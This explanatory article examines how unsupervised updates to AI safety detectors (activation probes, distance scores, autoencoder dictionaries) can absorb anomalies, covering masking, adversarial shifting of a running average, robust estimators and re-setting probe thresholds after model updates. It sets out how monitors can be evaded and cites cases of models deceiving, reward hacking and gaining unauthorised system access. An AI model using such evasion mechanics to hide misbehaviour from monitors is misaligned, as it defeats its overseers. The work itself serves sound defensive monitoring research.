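# Does adapting a safety detector to new data erase the anomalies it should flag?

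## What a detector treats as normal, and why that goes out of date

A safety detector is a program that monitors an AI system and flags inputs or internal computations that look dangerous. It might look for requests for help with a cyberattack, or for signs that a language model is deceiving its user. An *anomaly* is anything the detector should flag. To find anomalies, the detector compares each new case with a *reference*, the stored data or statistics that define what it treats as normal.

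As users bring new topics and developers replace the model, a detector's reference data go out of date and the detector starts to flag harmless inputs. The usual remedy is to update the detector on recent data. Labelling those data is expensive, so the update often uses unlabelled data, which is called *unsupervised adaptation*. If some of the recent data are anomalies, the update can shift what the detector treats as normal towards them. An *erasure* occurs when an update makes the detector pass an anomaly it used to flag.

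Many detectors read a model's *activations*, the numbers a neural network computes internally while processing an input, and reduce them to a score. A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and each of its layers computes a long list of numbers for every token. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) notes that these lists hold rich information about the model's computations but are opaque to human readers.

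### Distances, probes and dictionaries

The plainest detector measures how far an input lies from normal data. Li, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Zero-Shot Anomaly Detection via Batch Normalization*, write down a bare version:

S(x) = Σⱼ ((xⱼ − μⱼ) / σⱼ)²

Here xⱼ is the j-th number describing the input, and μⱼ and σⱼ are the mean and standard deviation of that number in the reference. Suppose a detector uses a single number, which in normal data has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2. An input with the value 18 is four standard deviations above the mean, so it scores 16.

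A *probe*, by contrast, is a small classifier that reads activations and learns from labelled examples of both benign and harmful inputs. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes at Google DeepMind to recognise prompts that ask Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks. The simplest kind multiplies each token's activations by learned weights, averages the results over the prompt and converts the average into a score between 0 and 1. If the score exceeds a set value, the system can step in instead of answering as usual. A probe learns what to treat as normal from the benign examples in its training data, although it stores no explicit description of normal inputs.

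The remaining approach relies on a *dictionary*, a learned set of feature directions whose sparse combinations approximate activations. The dictionary is usually learned with a sparse autoencoder, which rebuilds each activation x as a sum of a few directions, x̂ = Σₖ fₖdₖ, where fₖ is the strength of feature k. An operator can watch one feature, such as one that is strong when the text concerns hiding evidence, or watch the *reconstruction error*, ‖x − x̂‖², which measures how much of the activation the dictionary fails to reproduce. Watching the error assumes that a network which has learned to rebuild normal data will rebuild unusual data badly, a premise that *Invariant Anomaly Detection under Distribution Shifts* (Carvalho, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) explains for autoencoders in general. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) notes that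 sparse autoencoders and probes need a dictionary or labelled examples before they can work, so both are only as current as the data used to build them.

Probes are already in everyday use, largely because they add little computation to what the model already does to produce its activations. Google runs misuse probes in the public version of Gemini. In tests by Kramár's team, a probe that passed uncertain cases to a full language model missed fewer attacks than the language model alone, while using it less than 10% of the time. The probes in Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) detect reward hacking, in which a model games the measure that scores it, as it happens. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Monitors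 that read only the written reasoning may then miss more, and Lindsey treats this as a reason to hurry with monitors that inspect activations directly.

### Thresholds and error rates

The *threshold* is the score at or above which a detector raises a flag. It fixes two rates: the *false-positive rate* is the share of benign inputs that the detector flags, and the *true-positive rate* is the share of anomalies that it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both, or at best leaves them where they are, so a true-positive rate means little without the false-positive rate beside it. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, give the two together. They had Claude rate the safety of its own conversations, and at a false-positive rate of 1% it flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had marked as potentially harmful. (Harm that the stronger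 classifier missed does not count against the 78%.)

*AUROC* is the probability that a random anomaly scores above a random benign input, so perfect ranking gives 100% and guessing gives 50%. It does not depend on a threshold, which makes it convenient for comparing detectors but means it cannot reveal a badly placed threshold. *RankShift* (2026), a paper on detecting shifts in database records, reports an AUROC of 98.3% for its method on logs from the Thunderbird supercomputer, yet a threshold meant to allow 5% false alarms caught only 21.3% of the anomalies. If both figures describe the same test data, they are compatible only if the threshold flagged about 2% of benign cases or fewer, which would mean that the ranking was good but the threshold was far stricter than intended. An update that moves only the threshold can do the same damage without changing AUROC.

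### What changes, and what an update can alter

New kinds of input are the most familiar source of change. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short prompts did poorly on long ones, even though the model and the task were the same.

A new version of the monitored model has different weights, so the same text produces different activations. A frozen probe can therefore start raising false alarms even if users behave as before.

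The same model can also behave in new ways. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes incidents in which Claude models, running without cyber safeguards for evaluation, gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. A reference built from ordinary traffic would contain no such behaviour.

*Benign drift* is change that involves no behaviour the detector should flag. *Suspicious drift* is change that comes from such behaviour or contains it. The source of a change doesn't determine which kind it is. New conduct is the most obvious candidate for suspicious drift, but a new topic may also be a new style of attack, and a new model version may have learned to deceive.

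Developers can respond to drift by changing any of four things. They can move the threshold without changing the scores, but raising it lets through anomalies that score just above the old threshold. They can recompute the scaling statistics, μ and σ in the distance formula, which may move the centre of normal towards the anomalies. They can retrain weights, in the probe or in a larger network, which changes how the detector computes its score. Or they can refit the dictionary. If the dictionary gains a direction for the anomaly, it will reconstruct the anomaly well, and the reconstruction error that used to reveal it will disappear.

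### Two worlds with the same data

Carvalho and colleagues attribute the difficulty to how the task is defined. Anomalies are samples from a shifted version of the normal distribution, but a change in the environment also shifts the normal distribution. A detector has to flag the first kind of shift and tolerate the second. *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Multivariate Time Series across Heterogeneous Domains* (2025) explains that a model of the old data assigns low probability to both new normal samples and new anomalies.

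Suppose the one-number detector again has normal values in a bell curve around 10, with a standard deviation of 2 and a threshold of 9, which corresponds to three standard deviations. It flags about 0.3% of normal inputs. One week, 5% of the inputs form a new group around 18, with the same spread. In the harmless world, these are questions about a newly released programming language. In the deceptive world, they are cases where the model is misleading its users and happens to produce the same activations. The detector flags 84% of the new group in both worlds, which is a fairly good true-positive rate in the deceptive world but raises the false-positive rate to about 4.5% in the harmless one.

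Now the operator recomputes the mean and standard deviation from the week's unlabelled data. The mean moves to 10.4 and the standard deviation to 2.65, and the detector flags only 43% of the new group. The update removes about half of the flags on this group, which were false alarms if the group is harmless and correct detections if it is deceptive.

Any rule that updates the detector using only unlabelled data has this problem. Those data are identical in the two worlds, so the updated detector flags the same share of the new group, q, in both. Its error rate on that group is q in the harmless world and 1 − q in the deceptive one. These rates add up to 1, so in at least one of the worlds the detector gets at least half of the group wrong. Collecting more unlabelled data does not help, since those data would be identical too. Li and colleagues accept the same limit for their own method, and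 *Failing Loudly* (2018), a study of ways to detect shifts in data, cites the impossibility of correcting for a shift without assumptions.

Real deception may leave a trace in the activations that a new programming language would not, which would make the deceptive world contrived. But recognising that trace requires either labelled examples or an assumption about what it looks like, and the argument only concerns rules that have neither. There is also reason to expect deception and a new language to look alike to a detector that works on compressed features. Yang, Yu and Desell (2025), in *Can We Ignore Labels In Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, prove that if a network learns from an objective that is statistically independent of the distinction that matters, its most compact adequate representation carries no information about that distinction. In their example, a network learned from unlabelled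 photographs of faces. Its features responded only weakly to the regions around the eyebrows and mouth, and the detector built on them failed to pick out unfamiliar expressions. Exact independence is rare in practice, but they argue that near-independence is enough to make a detector unreliable.

The most direct way to find out whether a new group of inputs is harmless or deceptive is to label some of them. If the group is all of one kind, a person can settle the question by correctly judging a handful. If the group mixes harmless and deceptive inputs that have the same activations, labels will not separate them, and the detector needs some other signal.

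A *trusted set*, a reference whose examples people have checked and keep fixed, breaks the tie if it includes checked examples of the new topic. If it predates the topic, it only decides which error the detector will make: it goes on flagging the group, rightly in the deceptive world and wrongly in the harmless one. (Researchers often test such comparisons on backdoors, behaviour trained into a model that appears only when a particular trigger is present, because they then know which inputs are anomalous.)

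Otherwise the operator must assume something about how anomalies differ from normal data. Li and colleagues assume that most inputs in every batch are normal, which again makes a 5% minority suspect in both worlds. Carvalho and colleagues assume that the environment affects only some features of an input, while other features determine whether it is an anomaly. Their example is a fraud detector trained mostly on bank transactions from business hours. It may learn to rely on the time of day, and then flag honest customers who bank at night and miss fraud committed at noon. A detector that ignores the hour avoids both mistakes, provided the hour is irrelevant to fraud. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (2020) points out that such assumptions are critical to any detector and often go unstated.

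### Ten years of network traffic

Never updating a detector would avoid any risk of erasure from label-free updates. *AnoShift* (Dragoi, Burceanu and colleagues, 2022) measured how much worse detection gets without updates. It used network traffic from Kyoto University between 2006 and 2015, trained detectors on the years up to 2010, and tested them on three periods without updating them. Most of the detectors learned from normal traffic alone, but XGBoost, a standard classifier, learned from labelled examples of normal traffic and attacks.

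| Detector | AUROC, 2006–2010 | AUROC, 2011–2013 | AUROC, 2014–2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation Forest (how easily random splits isolate a point) | 86% | 75% | 27% |
| Deep SVDD (distance from a learned centre) | 93% | 87% | 35% |
| Autoencoder (reconstruction error) | 81% | 44% | 20% |
| XGBoost (labelled examples) | 99.8% | 98.6% | 39% |

By the last period, all four did worse than random guessing. At an AUROC of 20%, a benign connection scores higher than an attack in four random pairs out of five, and changing the threshold can't fix this because it doesn't change the ranking. XGBoost's decline also shows that training on labels from earlier periods does not ensure that a detector will work on current data.

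Normal traffic had moved away from the training data, while the attacks of 2014 and 2015 resembled the normal traffic of earlier years. Dragoi and colleagues suggest that one likely cause was the rise in lookups of internet addresses (DNS) from 4% of traffic in 2013 to 37% in 2014. Li and colleagues place more emphasis on attackers deliberately imitating normal traffic. *Anomaly Detection under Distribution Shift* (Cao, Zhu and Pang, 2023) describes the same two problems in images, where harmless pictures with a new background get high anomaly scores and some anomalies get low scores because their background looks like the training data.

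The Kyoto result is not a good guide to how large the collapse would be for language models. The data come from honeypots, decoy machines set up to attract attacks, so 89.5% of the connections are anomalies and the normal traffic covers a narrow range. On a public chatbot, most traffic would normally not be anomalous. The trouble Kramár's probes had with long prompts is closer evidence for language models, but it supports only the direction of the effect, not its size.

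*AnoShift* also doesn't show how much updating would have helped, because none of its detectors learned from anything after 2010. Li and colleagues later provided part of the answer with a method that recomputes its means and spreads from each incoming batch, attacks included. On the 2014–2015 traffic, it reached an AUROC of about 62%, which is still weak, while every frozen detector they tried scored at or below chance.

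## Averages and spreads that keep updating

The simplest adaptive detector keeps a running average of recent inputs and flags anything too far from it. If c is the average and r is a fixed radius, the detector flags an input x when ‖x − c‖ > r. To keep up with drift, it stores the last n inputs that it accepted. When it accepts a new one, it drops an old one, x_old, and moves the average:

c′ = c + (x − x_old)/n

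In a window of n stored inputs, each input has a weight of 1/n. A window of 1,000 therefore adapts to a change in traffic about ten times faster than a window of 10,000, but it also gives ten times as much weight to each anomaly it contains.

### How far hostile data can move the average

Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, calculated how far an adversary could shift such an average by sending data to the detector. To simplify the mathematics, they replaced x_old with the current average, which has the same expected effect as dropping a random stored input. Only accepted inputs update the average, so no single input can move it by more than r/n.

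If an adversary supplies all the data, these small shifts add up. After i inputs, the average over a window of n inputs can have moved by i/n radii, so n inputs can move it by a full radius. A detector that keeps all its old data is harder to move because each new input counts for less than the one before. Its average can move by at most ln(1 + i/n) radii, or about 2.4 radii when the fixed window would have allowed 10. But the detector also adapts more and more slowly to harmless change.

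The result is much better if harmless data keep arriving. Let ν be the share of incoming data that is hostile, and suppose the average has moved D radii from its original position. Hostile inputs push it outwards by at most ν/n radii per arrival, on average, while harmless inputs pull it back by (1 − ν)D/n. The pull grows with the displacement, and the two forces balance when ν = (1 − ν)D. The expected displacement therefore never exceeds

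D = ν/(1 − ν)

no matter how long the adversary continues. A hostile share of 5% moves the average by about 0.05 radii, and moving it by a full radius takes half of the data.

The bound assumes that harmless inputs average out at the original centre and lie within one radius of it, and that the detector keeps accepting all of them after the average has moved. It also assumes that hostile and harmless inputs arrive in random order, with a fixed probability ν that the next one is hostile. This matters because a burst of hostile inputs could fill much of a short window even if the hostile share over a month were low.

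Kloft and Laskov then dropped the assumption that the detector accepts every harmless input. They added a safeguard that restores a safe state and stops further updates if the false-positive rate exceeds a limit α. The bound becomes (ν + α(1 − ν))/((1 − ν)(1 − α)), which is still only 0.058 radii for ν = 5% and α = 0.5%. The operator has to know the false-positive rate to use this safeguard, and measuring it in their experiment required a separate set of requests known to be harmless.

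A displacement of 0.05 radii matters when anomalies lie close to the boundary. Kloft and Laskov tested the theory on real web requests and 20 classes of software exploit. The exploits lay only 0.06 to 0.18 radii outside the boundary, so the share of hostile data needed to hide them ranged from 5.5% to 15.2%. For one exploit, the predicted share was 15.2%, and in simulation the attack failed at 14% and succeeded at 16%.

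The argument doesn't depend on what the inputs represent, so it also applies to a detector that averages a language model's activations. Its weak point there is the assumption that harmless data don't drift, since drift is the reason for updating the detector. If the centre of the harmless data moves gradually, the same balance holds around the new centre. But if a new model version suddenly shifts the activations by more than a radius, the detector may reject nearly everything and never adapt.

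### Why updating the spread hides more

Many detectors also recompute the standard deviation and measure distance in units of it. This is more dangerous than keeping the radius fixed, because anomalies increase the standard deviation, so the same distance counts as fewer units.

Suppose normal values have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The operator refits the detector on data in which a fraction ε (the contamination share) are anomalies, all with the same value d. Before the refit, each anomaly scores d standard deviations.

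The normal values contribute nothing to the new mean, so it is εd. The new variance is the average square minus the square of the mean. Normal values have an average square of 1 and anomalies have a square of d², which gives

σ² = (1 − ε) + εd² − ε²d² = (1 − ε)(1 + εd²)

An anomaly now lies d − εd = (1 − ε)d from the mean. Dividing by the new standard deviation gives its new score:

score = d · √((1 − ε)/(1 + εd²))

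The table shows what this does to anomalies that originally scored 6.

| Contamination share | Score if only the mean is refitted | Score if mean and spread are refitted | Ceiling on the refitted score at any distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5.9 | 5.1 | 9.9 |
| 5% | 5.7 | 3.5 | 4.4 |
| 10% | 5.4 | 2.65 | 3.0 |
| 20% | 4.8 | 1.9 | 2.0 |

If anomalies make up a fraction ε of the data, refitting only the mean lowers their scores by that same fraction. Refitting the spread as well lowers their scores below a threshold of three standard deviations once they make up 7.5% of the data.

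The score stays limited even for more extreme anomalies. As d grows, they widen the spread almost as fast as they move away from the mean, so the score approaches √((1 − ε)/ε) without reaching it. At a 10% share that limit is exactly 3, so an alarm set at three standard deviations can never fire. In general, an alarm set at k standard deviations cannot detect such a group once its share reaches 1/(1 + k²), which is 10% for k = 3 but only 3.8% for k = 5. An operator who raises the threshold to avoid false alarms therefore also lowers the share of anomalies at which the detector fails.

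Statisticians call this the masking effect. Rousseeuw and Hubert (2017), in *Anomaly Detection by Robust Statistics*, illustrate it with five measurements of a length near 6.3, one of them misrecorded as 63.1. The error raises the standard deviation from 0.035 to 25.41, so the wrong value lies only 1.79 standard deviations from the mean, below their cutoff of 2.5. No single value among five can lie farther out, because the limit for a 20% share of the data is 2, or 1.79 with the usual sample formula, which divides by n − 1.

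Masking also occurs in less contrived data. Hubert, Debruyne and Rousseeuw (2017), in *Minimum Covariance Determinant and Extensions*, examined 59 Italian wines described by 13 chemical constituents. Distances based on the ordinary mean and covariance flagged none of the wines, whereas a robust version made seven stand out clearly. (The covariance matrix extends the variance to several dimensions by recording how each pair of measurements varies together.)

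Masking is worst when the anomalies all resemble one another, so scattered anomalies are easier to detect. If half lie at +d and half at −d, the mean stays at 0 and the score becomes d/√(1 − ε + εd²). When anomalies make up 10% of the data, an alarm set at three standard deviations can then fire, but only if d exceeds 9. If the anomalies are spread evenly over both sides of ten perpendicular directions, each direction receives only a tenth of the extra variance, and an anomaly at d = 6 still scores about 5.3 along its own direction.

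That is a concern for language models. A simple probe can detect deception only if deception shifts activations in a fairly consistent direction, and repeated deception would then widen the spread in that direction. The wider spread can also reveal the anomalies if someone compares it with a trusted set. Masking occurs only when several percent of the data is contaminated, and the table shows that 1% does little harm at this distance. Refitting on all the traffic of a large public service is probably less risky than refitting on one customer's data or one long agent run, where a single recurring misbehaviour could make up much of the sample.

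### Medians and trimmed covariance

Robust statistics replaces the mean and standard deviation with estimates that a minority of the data cannot carry far away. The usual measure of this resistance is the *breakdown point*, the smallest share of the data that someone would have to replace in order to push the estimate arbitrarily far. For the mean and the standard deviation it is effectively 0%, since one sufficiently extreme value is enough. (The detector in the previous bound avoids this only because it refuses to learn from inputs outside its radius.)

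The median and the median absolute deviation (MAD) both have a breakdown point of about 50%. The MAD is the median distance from the median, multiplied by 1.4826 so that it matches the standard deviation for bell-shaped data. The interquartile range, which is the width of the middle half of the data, has a breakdown point of 25%. Using the median and the MAD raises the score of the mistyped length in Rousseeuw and Hubert's example from 1.79 to 1,277.5.

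Anomalies can fall below the threshold even when the estimates have a high breakdown point. In the calculation above, with anomalies at d = 6, the median and MAD give a score of 5.1 at a 10% share, compared with 2.65 for the ordinary refit. But the score falls to 4.1 at 20% and to just below 3 at 30%. A three-standard-deviation alarm would then miss the anomalies, even though a 30% share is well below the level at which the estimates break down.

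The minimum covariance determinant (MCD), a form of trimmed covariance, is a common choice for data with several dimensions. It searches for the h observations, out of n, whose covariance matrix has the smallest determinant, which means they form the most compact cloud. It then computes the mean and covariance from those observations alone and rescales the covariance to make up for the missing outer points. Its breakdown point is roughly the share left out, so keeping 75% of the data protects against contamination of up to about 25%.

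Leaving out data makes the estimates noisier. According to Hubert and colleagues, an MCD that keeps half of the observations has a statistical efficiency of 6% in two dimensions, so it needs about 17 times as much clean data as the ordinary formula to estimate the variances equally precisely. Keeping 75% raises the efficiency to 26%. They describe a second pass that brings back observations close to the robust centre, which raises the half-sample version's efficiency to 45.5% without lowering its breakdown point.

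Activations are harder to handle because they usually have thousands of dimensions. Rousseeuw and Hubert write that the MCD needs more observations than dimensions and works best with at least five times as many. Above about 20 dimensions, they recommend other methods. They suggest reducing the data to a few robust principal components (the directions in which the bulk of the data varies most) or blending the covariance with a fixed target matrix. For a safety detector, reducing the dimensions may discard the directions in which anomalies differ from normal data.

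The MCD is also awkward to update continuously, because one new input can change which subset is most compact. Guillot, Godichon-Baggioni and colleagues (2026), in *Streaming robust covariance estimation and sequential outlier detection*, instead track the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the data. For each new input x, they move their estimate m towards it by

γ · (x − m)/‖x − m‖

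The fraction has a length of 1, so an extreme input moves the estimate no further than an ordinary one. They update the covariance in a similar way. Their method assumes that normal data come from a single fixed distribution, however, so it addresses contamination but not drift. (Medians can also replace averages inside a neural network that adapts to each batch.)

### What robustness costs when the drift is real

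A robust estimate changes little when a new group of inputs appears, whether or not the group is harmless. If the group at d = 6 were the harmless programming questions from the earlier example, the ordinary refit would stop flagging them once they made up 7.5% of the data, but the median and MAD would keep wrongly flagging them until they made up nearly 30%.

Engineers who track moving objects face a related problem. They often use a Kalman filter, an algorithm that estimates a changing quantity from noisy measurements. Ruckdeschel (2010), in *Optimally Robust Kalman Filtering at Work*, distinguishes passing measurement errors, which the filter should ignore, from real changes in the system, which it should follow as fast as possible. Immediately after a strange measurement, nobody can tell which has occurred. Filters built to withstand passing errors update even less than the ordinary Kalman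 filter when the system really changes, according to *Innovative And Additive Outlier Robust Kalman Filtering With A Robust Particle Filter* (2020).

Ruckdeschel runs a cautious filter and a fast one side by side. He uses the cautious filter's estimates by default and switches to the fast filter's after several surprising measurements in a row (five worked well in his examples). This separates brief disturbances from lasting changes, but a safety detector must also distinguish harmless lasting changes from harmful ones. If a model began to deceive its users and kept doing so, the combined filter would treat the deception as a real change in the system and adapt to it after a short delay.

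### Correcting a detector after contamination

Sometimes the damage is already done, and the operator has a detector that learned from contaminated data but no means of retraining it. Patra and Ben Taieb (2025), in *An Evidence-Based Post-Hoc Adjustment Framework for Anomaly Detection Under Data Contamination*, propose a correction called EPHAD that changes only the detector's output. It adds a second opinion to the existing score:

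new normality score = old normality score + T(x)/β

Here T(x) is any measure that is higher for inputs more likely to be normal, and β sets how much the old detector counts. A small β puts most of the weight on the new evidence, and a large β leaves the old score almost unchanged.

Patra and Ben Taieb prove when this correction brings a contaminated detector's model of normal data closer to the true distribution. If that model is a probability density f whose logarithm is the old score, the density moves closer exactly when the average of T(x)/β over truly normal inputs exceeds log E[exp(T(x)/β)], where E is the average over f. The evidence must therefore favour normal inputs by a clear enough margin. Checking this condition requires a sample of inputs known to be normal, and a closer density does not guarantee a better ranking of individual inputs.

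They tested EPHAD with a contamination share of 10%. For photographs, the evidence came from CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, which compared each picture with descriptions of normal and defective objects. For thermal images of a solar power plant, the evidence came from two simple rules about how quickly temperatures normally change and how far they stray from the daily average. The table gives AUROC for some of their results.

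| Detector and data | Contaminated detector | Evidence alone | EPHAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCore, factory products (ViSA) | 27.2% | 74.5% | 62.9% |
| CFLOW, everyday objects (CIFAR-10) | 65.5% | 98.6% | 97.4% |
| Reverse Distillation, factory products (RealIAD) | 89.1% | 65.7% | 69.4% |
| ForecastAD, solar plant | 90.5% | 69.5% | 93.5% |

The solar plant result best supports the method. The detector scored 94.9% when trained on clean data, and EPHAD recovered about two-thirds of the loss caused by contaminated data, using evidence that was weak by itself. The two large gains are less impressive because CLIP alone did better than CLIP and the detector combined. On RealIAD, the correction seriously hurt performance because it gave too much weight to evidence much worse than the detector.

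PatchCore's score of 27.2% is an example of anomalies becoming part of the reference. PatchCore stores features from its training images and measures how far new images are from them. In this test, the contaminating images also appeared in the test set, so the detector could find close matches for them in its memory. SoftPatch, which gives suspicious image patches less weight during training, reached 86.5% on the same data. Preventing contamination may therefore work better than correcting for it when retraining is possible.

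Choosing β is difficult without labels. Patra and Ben Taieb also tried an automatic rule that gives more weight to whichever source makes more confident predictions. On RealIAD it reached 72.8%, still far below the uncorrected detector. Confidence is also unreliable if contamination has made a detector confidently wrong.

EPHAD uses T(x) to supply information that the unlabelled data lack, so it does not show that unlabelled data alone can distinguish two worlds with identical data. For a language model, this evidence might come from a separate classifier that reads the conversation, or from a comparison with a trusted set. Computing it from the same recent traffic would be riskier. For tables of numbers, Patra and Ben Taieb often used the local outlier factor, which measures whether an input lies in a sparser region than its neighbours. A tight cluster of near-identical deceptive responses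 could pass that test, since each would have many close neighbours.

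## Re-setting a probe's threshold after the model changes

A running average can follow gradual changes in the inputs, but a new version of the monitored model may move all of a probe's scores at once. The response that takes the least work is to keep the probe and adjust only its threshold.

*Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (Shire and Kim, 2026) measures how badly an unadjusted threshold can fail and compares several repairs. The anomalies here are harmful prompts, which the probes are trained to detect. Each probe averages a model's activations over the tokens of a prompt, standardizes the averages using means and standard deviations from the training data, and combines them with learned weights. Shire and Kim trained each probe on 3,200 labelled prompts, about half of them harmful, and set its threshold to flag 1% of a separate set of benign prompts.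 They then replaced the model with its successor without changing the probe or its threshold.

### Eighteen tests of a frozen threshold

The 18 tests used pairs of public models with up to 9 billion parameters. Nine tests started from a *base model*, which has only learned to predict text, and in eight of those the successor was an *instruct* version, trained further to follow instructions. The other nine mostly went from one instruction-following model to the next. The prompts came from two labelled collections, Aegis 2.0 and WildGuardMix.

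Shire and Kim counted a threshold as failed if the false-positive rate at least doubled or fell by half or more. In the first group, the rate at least doubled in eight of the nine tests. In the second group, it doubled in two tests and fell sharply in one. The table shows some of the results.

| Update and prompt collection | False-positive rate, relative to before | True-positive rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
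| Mistral-7B v0.1, base to instruct (Aegis) | 17.4 times | 39.6% → 79.1% | 91.7% → 91.1% |
| Gemma-2-9B, base to instruct (Aegis) | 6.8 times | 41.3% → 68.1% | 92.0% → 92.1% |
| Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B, both base (Aegis) | 3.2 times | 42.0% → 57.0% | 91.6% → 91.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base to instruct (Aegis) | 1.6 times | 37.1% → 42.7% | 90.9% → 91.3% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.1 to v0.2 (WildGuardMix) | 0.055 times | 73.8% → 36.5% | 97.8% → 97.3% |

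In the worst case, shown in the first row, the share of benign prompts flagged rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. (The 17.4 is an average of ratios over 1,000 random splits of the benign prompts, so it differs from the ratio of these two averages.) The probe also caught twice as many harmful prompts, but an operator who had planned for one false alarm per hundred benign prompts would get about fifteen.

The last row is more dangerous. After the update, the probe missed almost two-thirds of the harmful prompts, up from about a quarter. False alarms also nearly disappeared, so an operator who watched only the number of alarms might think the traffic had become safer.

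The higher failure rate in the first group does not prove that base-to-instruct updates are worse, because Shire and Kim fed the first group's models plain text but gave the instruct models in the second group prompts in their usual chat format. The second group, in which three of nine thresholds failed, is closer to what a chatbot operator faces. The direction of failure also depends on how the probe reads the prompt. In a variant that read only the last position of the formatted prompt, three of the nine second-group thresholds became too strict and none became too loose, although this variant also used newly selected layers and training settings.

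When thresholds were set to flag 5% of benign prompts, six of the 18 failed, compared with 11 when they were set to flag 1%.

The fine-tuning data also mattered. Shire and Kim fine-tuned Mistral-7B v0.1 on general instructions and, separately, on safety data from PKU-SafeRLHF. After the same number of training steps, the safety data had moved the false-positive rate 5.5 to 5.8 times as far from its target, on a logarithmic scale, as the general instructions had. They suggest that safety training pushes benign prompts towards the side that the probe treats as harmful. Each comparison rests on a single training run, but the result suggests that an update meant to make a model safer can disrupt the detector that monitors it.

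### Why AUROC misses both failures

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If an update adds the same amount to every score, or multiplies every score by the same positive factor, AUROC stays the same, but many prompts may cross the threshold.

Suppose benign scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of them. An update then multiplies every score by 1.2 and adds 0.5, which leaves AUROC unchanged. The threshold is now (2.33 − 0.5)/1.2 ≈ 1.5 standard deviations above the benign mean, so the detector flags about 6.4% of benign prompts.

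*Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence* (Varshney, 2026) used artificial scores to separate the effect of an outdated threshold from a real loss of signal. Shifting every score by the same amount left AUROC unchanged, but accuracy at the old threshold fell from 73.5% to 55.0%, close to guessing. Choosing a new threshold recovered 91% of the accuracy lost to a large shift. When Varshney weakened the signal relative to the noise, a new threshold recovered only 17% to 37% of the loss. Regressing the new scores on the old scores for the same inputs can show which problem has occurred.

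Shire and Kim's updates look mostly like shifts and stretches. To test this, they took each benign prompt's old score x and predicted its new score from only two properties of the distribution, the mean and the standard deviation:

x̃ = μ₁ + (x − μ₀) · σ₁/σ₀

Here μ₀ and σ₀ are the mean and standard deviation of the benign scores before the update, and μ₁ and σ₁ are the same quantities afterwards. They then counted how many predicted scores reached the old threshold. In the second group of updates, they recorded this *two-moment model*'s predictions for 63 combinations of update and layer before they had any evaluation scores. The predicted change in the false-positive rate was within a factor of 1.5 of the actual change in 90.5% of the combinations, compared with 73.0% for a version that shifted the scores without stretching them.

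Many of the 63 rates barely changed, which makes them easy to predict. Among the 22 that moved noticeably, the model was within a factor of 1.5 for 77% of them, compared with 41% for the shift alone. The model can explain a change only after it has happened, because it needs the new mean and standard deviation of the same prompts.

Some disturbances can damage the ranking itself. *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (2026) simulated drift by adding small perturbations to the embeddings that a safety classifier reads. AUROC fell from 85% to 50%, which is no better than guessing, while the classifier's average confidence fell by only 14%. Changing the threshold cannot fix a detector in that state. These perturbations were artificial, however, and in Shire and Kim's 18 tests of released models, AUROC never changed by more than 0.58 percentage points.

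### Checking the threshold without new labels

The two-moment model suggests a simple check that an operator can run after each update. It requires the benign prompts originally used to set the threshold, which serve as a trusted set, and access to the new model. The operator runs these prompts through the new model and computes

G = Φ̄((T − μ₁)/σ₁) / Φ̄((T − μ₀)/σ₀)

T is the threshold, and Φ̄(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies more than z standard deviations above its mean. G therefore estimates the factor by which the false-positive rate has changed, which would be about 6.4 in the example above. Shire and Kim raised an alarm if G was at least 2 or at most 0.5.

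They tested this *estimated-rate check* on 156 combinations of update and layer from the first group, using different benign prompts to measure the actual rates. It flagged 91.8% of the thresholds that had failed and cleared 89.8% of those that had not. It did much worse on the Qwen2.5 update, where it missed about two-thirds of the few failures.

| Check | Failed thresholds flagged | Sound thresholds cleared |
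|---|---|---|
| Estimated false-positive rate | 91.8% | 89.8% |
| Direct count of stored benign prompts above the threshold | 93.6% | 88.6% |
| General test for any change in the score distribution (Kolmogorov–Smirnov) | 96.6% | 54.3% |
| Fall in AUROC | 1.9% | 100% |

The direct count is easier to explain and works about as well. It still makes mistakes because only about ten of 1,000 benign prompts score above a 1% threshold, so the count varies a lot by chance. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, a common check for drift in classifier scores, reacts to changes anywhere in the distribution, including many that don't affect the threshold.

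The AUROC check flagged a probe if its AUROC had fallen by at least five percentage points or had dropped below 70%. It found two of the roughly one hundred failures. Comparing the models' activations directly was no more reliable. Between Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, centred kernel alignment, a standard similarity measure for which 1 is a perfect match, was at least 0.993 at every layer, yet the false-positive rate tripled.

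### Re-setting on benign prompts

If the false-positive rate has changed, the operator can use the stored benign prompts' new scores to reset the threshold so that it flags 1% of them. In Shire and Kim's first group of tests, this brought the average false-positive rate back to between 0.98% and 1.02%. Fresh benign prompts from the same source worked just as well.

The repair works because the false-positive rate depends only on benign inputs, so an operator can set it correctly without knowing what harmful prompts look like or how common they are. *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production* (Berlin, 2026) applies the same principle to security detectors at Cisco. Each time developers retrain a detector, the method converts its raw scores to a fixed scale where each value always corresponds to the same false-positive rate. Other systems that use the scores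 can then keep their thresholds.

Berlin also gives a rule for how many benign examples this takes. To estimate a false-positive rate p with a relative error of at most r in about 95% of cases, one needs roughly

n = 4/(r²p)

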